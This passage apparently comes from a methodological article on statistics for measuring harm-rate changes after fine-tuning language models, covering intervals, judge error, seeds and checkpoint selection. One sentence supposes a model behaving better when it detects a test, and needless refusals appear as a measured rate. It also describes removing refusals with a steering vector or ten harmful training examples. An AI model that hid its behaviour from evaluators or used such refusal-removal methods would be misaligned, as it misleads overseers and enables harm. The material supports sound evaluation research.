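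Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%, generated 200 test sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval stayed close to its target coverage even in the smaller sets, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

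Few of those simulated rates were near zero, where the shortfall can be much larger than 2.5 points. If the true rate is 1% and the set has 100 prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful response is 37%, and the normal interval then always misses the true rate. Its coverage is therefore only 63%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) included rarer outcomes. The simulations behind its software, evalstats, used 12 true rates from 2% to 98% and sets of up to 100 items, with 2,000 repetitions of each combination.

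| 95% interval | Average coverage | Worst combination | Coverage with 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% |

The gap was smaller when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, where the normal interval contained the true value 90.6% of the time and the Wilson interval 95.8%.

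The bootstrap is a convenient method for corrected rates, but it fails when a sample contains no harmful responses. No resample can contain one either, so the interval again collapses to zero.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which they consider too wide. That seems right for a typical benchmark score. But when someone will quote the upper end as a limit on harm, an interval that is slightly too wide is a smaller mistake than one that is too narrow.

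All these intervals are for the rate of harm as labeled, which can differ from the true harm rate. For the judge's 19 flags on the starting model, the Wilson interval is 3.1% to 7.3%. This is a sound interval for the flagged rate, but it excludes the true harm rate of 1%. An interval for the harm rate must also include the uncertainty in the correction for the judge's errors.

### When no response is harmful

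A developer who finds no harm in n responses can still put an upper limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is θ, the chance that n independent responses are all harmless is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A clean result on 100 prompts allows a true rate of up to 3%. On the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench it allows up to 0.7%, and on the 520 of AdvBench up to 0.57%, or one harmful response in 174. (The exact interval in the table above gives 0.92% for 400 prompts instead of 0.75% because it leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.)

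So a model with no harmful responses in 100 prompts could have three times the running example's starting harm rate. If the evaluation finds no harmful responses before or after fine-tuning, both harm rates are probably below the limit, but they could still differ.

The rule assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches a share Se of harmful responses, the flagged rate is at least Se × θ, and false alarms can only raise it. No flags in n responses therefore limit the harm rate to about

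θ ≤ 3 / (n × Se)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 flags none of the responses to 400 prompts, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.88% instead of 0.75%. With a sensitivity of 0.1, it is 7.5%. If the sensitivity is unknown, there is no useful limit, because a judge that never flags anything would give the same clean result for any model.

The estimate of the judge's sensitivity is also uncertain. If the judge caught 34 of 40 harmful responses in the validation set, the lower end of the Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 0.71. Using that value raises the limit to about 1.1%, which is the more cautious figure to publish.

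The judge in the running example would raise about 16 false alarms on a completely harmless model, so it would almost never return zero flags. A developer who got no flags from it would have reason to suspect a software fault. But the formula also works if people read all the flagged responses and find none harmful.

### When the starting rate is zero

Suppose people find no harmful responses among 400 before fine-tuning and 8 among 400 after. The risk ratio is 8 divided by 0, which is undefined. A common fix is to add a small number to each count, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. Adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 17, and adding 1 gives 9.

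The difference has no such problem. It is 2 points, and an interval that Newcombe published in 1998 builds its limits from the two Wilson intervals. With l and u for the lower and upper Wilson limits,

lower limit = (θ̂₁ − θ̂₀) − √[(θ̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − θ̂₀)²]

upper limit = (θ̂₁ − θ̂₀) + √[(u₁ − θ̂₁)² + (θ̂₀ − l₀)²]

Here the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.9 points. Bowyer and colleagues say Newcombe's method is better than the normal interval for a difference, but harder to find in standard software.

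The data also set a lower limit on the ratio. If the true ratio is R and harm is rare, each harmful response has a chance of R/(1 + R) of coming from the fine-tuned model. All 8 did, and the smallest R for which that has a 2.5% chance solves

[R/(1 + R)]⁸ = 0.025, so R = 1.7

The developer can therefore report "0 of 400 before and 8 of 400 after, a rise of 2.0 percentage points (0.6 to 3.9), and a ratio of at least 1.7". The developer can also use the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues to calculate the probability that the fine-tuned model is more harmful. Here it is 99.8%, assuming all rates were equally plausible beforehand.

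### Using the same prompts twice

Both models answered the same 400 prompts, but the tests so far have treated the two sets of answers as unrelated. Some prompts are more likely than others to lead to a harmful response or a false alarm, whichever model answers. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes that shared variation.

Suppose the judge's 19 flags before fine-tuning and 29 after overlap as follows.

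| | Flagged after | Not flagged after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Not flagged before | 24 | 357 | 381 |
| Total | 29 | 371 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the 38 prompts on which the verdict changed. If fine-tuning made no difference to the flagged rate, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like 38 tosses of a fair coin. The simplest version calculates

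(24 − 14)² / (24 + 14) = 2.63

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.105. For small counts the coin-toss probabilities are better. The chance of 24 or more heads in 38 tosses is 7.2%, of which exactly 24 heads accounts for 3.5%. The "mid-p" version, which Arawjo recommends, counts only half of that 3.5% and then doubles the total to cover both directions, giving 0.108.

The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.137. Pairing helped only a little because few prompts were flagged both before and after fine-tuning. If 15 prompts had been flagged both times, 4 only before and 14 only after, the totals would still be 19 and 29 and the unpaired p-value 0.137, but McNemar's mid-p value would be 0.019. A reader who has only the totals can't tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to publish the verdict on every prompt.

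Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary prompt to each group of prompts whose results changed and then applies the normal formula for paired data. For the rise of 2.5 points, the interval is −0.6 to 5.6, compared with −0.8 to 5.8 from the unpaired normal formula. In the evalstats simulations, the coverage of the Bonett–Price interval never fell below 91.7%, while that of the paired Bayesian interval recommended by Bowyer and colleagues fell as low as 89.0%. The bootstrap's coverage averaged 78.1%.

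Reading the flagged responses helps the developer much more than choosing a better test. For the 3 and 14 harmful responses that people confirmed in the previous section, McNemar's mid-p value is below 0.01 no matter how many prompts the two groups have in common.

### How many prompts a study needs

A developer should choose the number of prompts before the test, starting from the smallest rise worth detecting. With separate prompts for each model, a two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of finding a true change from rate p₀ to p₁ if each model answers about

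n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

prompts. With an imperfect judge, p₀ and p₁ are flagged rates. The table applies the formula to a perfect judge, to the judge in the running example, and to that judge when people read every flag and remove the false alarms.

| True change | Perfect judge | Example judge | Example judge, flags read by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 200 | 320 | 240 |
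| 1% → 4% | 420 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 1% → 2% | 2,300 | 11,800 | 2,700 |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 23,500 | 945,000 | 28,000 |

Telling a 1% harm rate from a 2% rate takes five times as many prompts with the example judge as with a perfect one. The judge shrinks the measured difference to 0.81 points, which would by itself require about 1.5 times as many prompts, and its false alarms more than triple the variance. Having people read the flagged responses avoids most of this increase. With 2,700 prompts per model, they would read about 285 flagged responses in total, and the developer would need about 9,000 fewer prompts per model.

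With 400 prompts and no human reading, the developer in the running example had only a 30% chance of a significant result, even though harm had quadrupled. Perfect labels would have raised that chance to 78%. A report of "no significant increase" from such a test is very weak evidence of safety.

Kaur calculated the power of eight public test sets to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting this would take 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test. In a one-sided test, AdvBench's 520 prompts give a 23% chance of detecting it, HarmBench's 400 give 19%, and even the largest set's 2,100 give only 59%. Kaur warns against comparing the sets too literally, because two of them don't measure harmful responses: one measures needless refusals and the other is a multiple-choice test. But the power depends only on the number of prompts and the assumed rates, so the figures still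 show how well tests of these sizes can detect such a change.

Pairing can lower the prompt counts in the table. In the running example, it reduces the variance by 16%, so the developer could use about 16% fewer prompts. However, adding prompts does not account for variation between training runs.

### Why repeated samples are not new prompts

Few benchmarks have thousands of prompts, so it is tempting to sample each prompt many times instead. With 25 responses to each of 400 prompts, a developer has 10,000 responses. But responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between them and k the number per prompt, the responses carry about as much information as

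n × k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where n is the number of prompts. The expression in square brackets is called the design effect. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 8.2, so the 10,000 responses are worth about 1,220. More sampling hardly helps from there, because the total can never exceed 400/0.3, or about 1,330.

Repeated samples are fully useful if the developer wants to know only how the model behaves on these 400 prompts, because the only uncertainty then comes from the model's random choice of words. For claims about similar prompts that users might write, the sample of prompts limits what the developer can conclude.

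Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite. Ten thousand responses to the original wording would probably have included no harmful ones.

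Kaur gives an example of the confusion this causes. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports 4 cases, out of 328 prompts, in which the model's response was worse than a fixed refusal. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not publish how many were worse. The share of bad responses, which is closer to what users would experience, can't be calculated from the card.

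Different prompts can also be near-copies of each other. If outcomes among SORRY-Bench's ten prompts for each kind of risk had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the 440 prompts would give about as much information as 230 independent ones. Finding no harmful responses would then be consistent with a harm rate of up to about 1.3% instead of 0.7%. Kaur treats using 230 in place of 440 as a rough guide and recommends calculating the published interval with a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group.

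When each prompt is sampled repeatedly, the simplest sound analysis is to calculate each model's share of harmful responses to each prompt, then compare the two models prompt by prompt, with the prompt as the unit. Even this analysis needs care when there are few groups. In simulations of grouped questions by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on the normal approximation were too narrow in small samples, even after the standard adjustment for grouping. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size tested.

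### Estimating very rare harms

By the rule of three, showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one response in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent prompts without a single case. Harms that rare still matter for a chatbot that answers millions of requests a day. Several methods are designed to measure them without waiting for them to occur.

Angell and colleagues first showed how often apparently safe models fail when given the same request repeatedly. They sampled 10,000 responses from each of five models to each of 313 harmful requests, at temperature 1 and without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response, but 74.0% got at least one in 10,000 samples. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

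With this many attempts, a judge that flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag 63% of completely safe requests at least once. The low figure for Olmo implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's responses, assuming its errors were evenly spread. The judge could still be less accurate on Llama's responses.

To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. The copy produces harmful responses often, and each one then counts in proportion to how probable it was under the original model:

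estimated rate = average of [P(response | original) / P(response | unsafe copy)] × (1 if flagged, otherwise 0)

A flagged response that is 1,000 times as probable under the unsafe copy as under the original model counts as a thousandth of a response. The weighted average is unbiased if the copy can produce every response the original can, but it is precise only if the copy's harmful responses resemble the original's. The researchers therefore mix the two models, or let the copy write only the opening words, and choose the version that gives the most stable estimates.

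The results matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest harms, because a harm with that probability would appear only about once in 10,000 ordinary samples.

Importance sampling requires the model's weights, which developers who fine-tune through a company's service don't have. It also estimates how often the judge flags responses instead of how often responses are harmful. If the true harm rate is one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags even one harmless response in 1,000, false alarms will outnumber harmful responses by about ten to one.

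A related method searches for risky prompts instead of risky responses. Kim, Gu and colleagues found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a small share of inputs causes most of a model's failures. Their method learns to sample those inputs more often and corrects for the oversampling, which let them estimate failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. They tested it on maths problems built from templates, where a program can vary the numbers and check the answers. Harmful requests have no such templates, so the saving may not carry over to them.

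### Forecasting harm at a larger scale

A developer may also want to know what will happen when users send far more prompts than the test contained. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that produced no harm in the test may still have a probability of, say, one in 5,000, and these small numbers contain information that a count of harmful responses misses. If the prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one response, then

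chance of at least one harmful response = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk comes from the few most dangerous prompts, so the method concentrates on them. It converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that among the highest scores

log(share of prompts that score above s) ≈ a × s + b

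The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. From a test of 1,000 prompts, they can predict the score of the worst prompt in 100,000.

The paper tests its forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, highlights this figure, but over the wider range of test sizes in the paper it was 72%, with an average error of a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was worse and forecast too low a probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

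Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which a computer can calculate without sampling. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full responses and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which would be false if attackers adapted to the model. Only ten scores determine the line, so a different test set can noticeably change the forecast. The main limitation for a fine-tuning study is the size of the error. Forecasts that are often wrong by a factor of ten can indicate that a harm will probably appear after release, but they can't show that fine-tuning raised the harm rate fourfold.

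### What a clean benchmark cannot certify

Kaur argues that for the rarest harms no ordinary benchmark of a feasible size can provide useful evidence of safety. The argument compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is θ or that it is half of θ. A clean result on n prompts favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of

[(1 − θ/2) / (1 − θ)]ⁿ

With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, this factor is about 14 if θ is 1% but only 1.3 if θ is 0.1%, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Reaching a factor of ten takes 458 prompts if θ is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 460,514 if it is 0.001%. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a clean result can't reach even a factor of two for rates below about one in 70,000.

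The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but the limit of 100,000 responses is an assumption, and a large company could sample many more. However, Kaur's calculation requires independent trials, and it is harder to write that many prompts that are really different from each other. Kaur also doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, since nobody has good estimates of the rates.

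The argument applies to any test, but a more discriminating test needs far fewer trials. Suppose a team of experts would get dangerous help from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, that favours safety by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the experts send hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. The team must also succeed less often against safe models than unsafe ones, because if it would succeed against 90% of both, its failure would not be evidence of safety.

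To estimate the 90%, the team has to practise on a model known to give dangerous help. Researchers running a fine-tuning study can make one with little data, since ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. The estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves better when it detects a test, and the team's failure to elicit dangerous help would then be weaker evidence of safety than calculated.

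## Variation between training runs and choice among checkpoints

The intervals and prompt counts so far describe one finished model. They can support the claim "this fine-tuned model is less safe than its starting model", which is what a developer needs to know before releasing it. The claim "fine-tuning on this data makes models less safe" is about a procedure, and a single model is only one outcome of that procedure. The outcome depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines the order of the training examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the added parameters. Training again with another seed produces a different model.

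The sample size for the claim about the procedure is the number of training runs, however many prompts each model answers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Treating the packets as a million separate experiments is called pseudoreplication. Saving several checkpoints during one run doesn't increase the sample size either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats such checkpoints as repeated measurements of the same run.

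### Five runs of each recipe

Fraser and colleagues measured this variation. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on a sample of Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 checkpoints. The models answered the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and the benchmark's evaluator judged whether they had fulfilled the requests. To isolate the effect of sampling responses, the researchers also tested some models five times at 0.7 without retraining them. Results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the starting models.

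Among many combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, the widest gap between seeds was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where the flagged rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Most combinations varied less. Some of the gap probably came from sampling the responses. If all responses were independent draws, five tests of one unchanged model at this rate would span about 4.6 points on average, so sampling could account for up to about half of the gap.

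Every fine-tuned version of the two open models was clearly less safe than its starting model, regardless of seed. A researcher with one run would have got the direction of this effect right but could have been wrong about smaller effects. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a single seed could have shown the opposite. The GPT-4o-mini models, which became safer on average, also varied widely across five seeds.

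Other studies have found smaller differences between seeds. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained on several tasks in turn had flagged rates of 75.3% for Mistral (standard deviation 1.3 points over three seeds) and 41.0% for Llama (2.5 points). *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds at matching points in training. The unsafe rate differed by at most 2.3 points, but the rate of needless refusals differed by up to 8.0 points.

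Repeating fine-tuning with several seeds measures variation for only one dataset and one starting model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models pre-trained on 25 different datasets, using three pre-training seeds per dataset and two safety-training seeds. The pre-training dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the 150 models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, and the pre-training seed for 32%. The safety-training seed, which changed only the order of the examples, accounted for the remaining 19%. These shares are imprecise, and the interval for the safety-training seed runs from 11% to 37%. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that data sampling caused more variation than the other sources of chance in training. A claim about fine-tuning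 on "medical data" in general therefore needs results from several medical datasets, and preferably several starting models.

### Four sources of chance

Suppose a study trains R models, gives all of them the same n prompts, samples k responses to each prompt and has the judge read each response j times. If the prompts are about equally difficult for every run, the variance of the average flagged rate is

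variance = V(seeds)/R + V(prompts)/n + V(responses)/(R·n·k) + V(judge)/(R·n·k·j)

Each V is the variance that one source contributes to a single verdict. The first term shrinks only with more training runs, and the second only with more prompts. More responses or judge readings shrink only the last two terms. If some prompts are harder for particular runs, the variance has a further term, which shrinks as either R or n grows.

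Random sampling can change the results for many individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), an average of 19.4% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance across repeated tests at temperature 1.0. The figure was 7.8% at temperature 0, so results based on one response per prompt aren't perfectly repeatable there either.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that sampling responses usually added more noise to the difference between models than the choice of questions did. Averaging several responses per prompt can therefore considerably reduce the noise in a paired comparison.

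The judge's term covers only the variation in its scores when it rereads the same response, so averaging repeated readings doesn't correct a judge that is always too strict. On one chatbot benchmark in *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in strictness between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance under default settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends showing how the result changes with temperature and scoring method, because averaging within one setting can't remove their effects.

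An error bar "over five seeds" may not include any variation between training runs. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) used five seeds to vary the attack and the sampled responses. Its safety rates had standard deviations of up to 4.8 points on 100 prompts, but these don't measure how much the rates would change if the model were retrained.

### An interval from five runs

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, use a simpler model with two levels. Applied to harm rates, it is

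measured rate of a run = average rate of the recipe + effect of the seed + error from the test

If σ is the standard deviation of the seed effects and each run gets its own n prompts, a measured rate has a variance of about σ² + θ(1 − θ)/n.

Suppose the developer in the running example repeats the fine-tuning with five seeds and tests each model on 400 fresh prompts, with perfect labels. The models give 16, 9, 24, 13 and 18 harmful responses, or 4.0%, 2.25%, 6.0%, 3.25% and 4.5%. The mean is 4.0% and the standard deviation, s, is 1.40 points. The 95% interval for the recipe's average rate is

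mean ± t × s/√R = 4.0 ± 2.78 × 1.40/√5, or 2.3% to 5.7%

The multiplier t is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. With three runs it would be 4.30, and with two runs it would be 12.7. If the starting rate were known to be exactly 1%, the interval for the average rise would be 1.3 to 4.7 points.

Pooling all 2,000 responses as if they came from one model would give an interval of 3.1% to 4.9%, which is half as wide because it ignores variation between seeds. Two developers with one run each could also have reached very different conclusions from the same data. The one with 9 harmful responses would have reported that the harm rate roughly doubled, and the one with 24 that it rose sixfold.

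Testing error alone would give a standard deviation of 0.98 points at a rate of 4%. Variation between seeds therefore has a standard deviation of about √(1.40² − 0.98²), or 1.0 point. The table uses that value to show the effect of adding prompts and runs.

| Training runs | Prompts per run | Total responses | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 1.40 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.09 points |
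| 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1.00 points |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.63 points |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 0.31 points |

With one run, the error can't fall below 1.0 point no matter how many prompts the developer adds. Spreading 2,000 responses over five runs gives a much better estimate than taking them all from one run.

All five models usually answer the same 400 prompts. Knopov and Shvai show that the same kind of interval then applies to the average rate on those prompts. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that a different set of 400 prompts would have been harder.

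A small number of runs also gives a poor estimate of the variation between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, two of three identical training runs scored near 76% and the third scored 68.7%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Rare bad runs are easy to miss in such a small sample, and they matter to a developer who will release only one model.

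### Picking the best of many checkpoints

A training run produces several checkpoints, and the developer has to choose which one to report. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, all with a true harm rate of 5%, and tests each on 400 prompts with independent errors. Each checkpoint will give 20 harmful responses on average, but the lowest count among them will average about 12, or 3%. A developer who reports that checkpoint will appear to have reduced the harm rate by 40%, although its true rate is still 5%. With five checkpoints the lowest rate would average 3.8%, and with 100 it would average 2.5%.

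Ordinary significance tests don't account for the choice among checkpoints. A single checkpoint with a 5% harm rate has a 3.6% chance of giving 12 or fewer harmful responses out of 400, a result that would look like a significant reduction. With 20 such checkpoints, the chance that at least one gives a result that low is 52%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a formula for how far the best result overstates the truth:

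overstatement = (1 − h²) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured rates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is how many standard deviations the best result lies from the average. For 20 candidates, κ is 1.87. If all the checkpoints are equally harmful, h² is zero and s is 1.09 points, so the overstatement is 2.0 points. If real differences were as large as the testing errors, h² would be 0.5 and s would be 1.54. The chosen checkpoint's measured rate would then average about 2.1% and its true rate about 3.6%, so it would be safer than the average checkpoint by only half as much as measured.

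In practice, researchers usually test checkpoints on the same prompts, so the errors in the measured harm rates tend to be correlated. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the false reduction in the example, from 2 points to 1. Conversely, a researcher who reports the most harmful of 20 checkpoints will exaggerate the damage from fine-tuning.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the gain from choosing the best checkpoint in 75 training runs for maths and common-sense questions. They repeatedly split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it but only 0.05 points better on the other, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

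Comparisons of safety methods can have the same bias when researchers pick each method's safest checkpoint and report its score on the prompts they used to pick it.

### Choosing without the bias

The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its harm rate on another. In the example with 20 equally harmful checkpoints, the chosen checkpoint's measured harm rate would return to 5% on average with a fresh set. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models understand implied meaning, chooses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a separately generated set that shares no items with the final tests.

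Researchers with only one set of prompts can split it in half many times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* uses 200 such splits and reports the checkpoint chosen most often. Scores on the halves not used for choosing matched the published scores, so the choice of checkpoint had not inflated the published scores. In one case, though, the researchers overrode the rule and reported step 25 instead of step 125 because they preferred its broader answers.

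Choosing the rule before training prevents such exceptions. Always reporting the final checkpoint requires no extra prompts, and in the study of 75 runs it reduced accuracy only slightly. It may be a poor rule for safety, because harmful compliance can rise with further training while needless refusals fall. A developer who wants to balance the two can instead set acceptable limits for each before training and use them to choose a checkpoint on the selection set.

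Testing many models, datasets or types of harm creates a similar problem. Among 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each result would need p < 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Researchers can avoid much of the loss of power by naming one main comparison in advance and labelling the others exploratory. They need to count every comparison they made, including those they left out of the paper.

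### When one mitigation method seems to beat another

Papers on preventing harmful fine-tuning often rank methods by differences of a few points, usually from one run per method. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, show how easily such a ranking can change. Their method, BECON, prepares a model before release so that later training on harmful data has less effect. In their main results, RepNoise, an older method, did better than BECON after 20 passes through the harmful data, so they ran both methods with two more seeds.

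| Harmful score (lower is safer) | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 ± 14.84 |
| BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 ± 1.66 |

RepNoise beat BECON by nearly 12 points with the first seed and lost by 12 or more with each of the others. Averaged over all seeds, BECON did better by 6.8 points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −30 to 43. There is stronger evidence that RepNoise's results varied much more between seeds than BECON's.

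Nguyen and colleagues deserve credit for publishing all the seeds, but they reran only two settings, and RepNoise had beaten their own method, BECON, in both. A rival's best results are the most likely to have benefited from luck, so they would tend to get worse when rerun even if the original ranking were right. It would have been fairer to also rerun some settings where BECON had won.

Every method being compared should also be run with the extra seeds. *HARC* (2026) reports three training runs for its own method and one for each rival. BECON's small spread across runs would have predicted RepNoise's very poorly, and consistent results for one method can't show whether a rival had an unlucky run.

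Small prompt sets make the rankings even less reliable. Beyer and colleagues found safety evaluations with as few as 40 prompts, and calculated that key results of one published comparison would have been inconclusive if it had used only public datasets. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, used ten prompts and one run per method. With the method that best preserved refusals, the model refused five of the ten requests, which is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. They rightly describe the differences between methods as an observed pattern that their test could not distinguish from chance.

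To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two methods, a study needs about

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d², or roughly 16 × s²/d²

With a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, like that of the Llama models trained on several tasks in turn, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 100. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when s comes from a small pilot study.

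A claim that two methods are equally safe needs its own test, since a non-significant difference may only mean there were too few runs. Researchers choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Knopov and Shvai applied this test to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The methods differed by less than 0.006 in area under the ROC curve, within the margin of 0.01. But with two runs per method, the test had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Reaching an 80% chance would have taken about 12 runs per method, even if the two were truly identical.

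## What a fine-tuning safety study should report

Readers can correct a flagged rate, compare two models prompt by prompt or recalculate an interval if the study publishes the necessary numbers, but few studies do. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Several groups have proposed reporting rules for AI evaluations, and medical journals have used checklists for decades, but none of these covers everything that can distort a change in harm rate after fine-tuning.

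### What existing proposals cover

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies ordinary survey statistics to language model evaluations, treating benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population. It recommends publishing a standard error with every score, accounting for groups of related questions, comparing models question by question, and calculating statistical power beforehand. Fiedler calls it a strong precedent for reporting uncertainty. But Miller's methods assume each score is correct, so a developer who applied them to the judge in the running example would calculate a valid interval around an incorrect estimate.

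Beyer and colleagues examine the steps that come before the statistical analysis. They ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several setups that a careful researcher might choose. These differed in details such as the chat template (the hidden markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer) and the model's numerical precision. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests with a system prompt and on 47% without one.

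Beyer and colleagues also had two popular judges label more than five million responses. The gap between the judges' rates depended on the model and reached 24% (presumably percentage points), even though all four models derived from Mistral 7B. So further training of a single model can be enough to make two judges' rates diverge. They want anyone who proposes a new attack or defence to check about 100 responses by hand, but they give no method for using the result to correct the published rate.

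Fiedler's checklist has seven points. A report should:

1. say whether its rates are corrected, and how;
2. treat a comparison between models as a separate task from scoring one model;
3. say whether the models share a validation set, and how large it is;
4. give intervals and name the sources of chance they include;
5. give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J;
6. give the difference in J between the models;
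7. weaken its claim if these figures look bad.

The last point is unusual because most checklists cover what researchers must disclose, not how strongly they may state their conclusions. Fiedler compared finished models, so the list doesn't cover training runs or the choice of checkpoint. It also omits the definition of the outcome and the raw counts.

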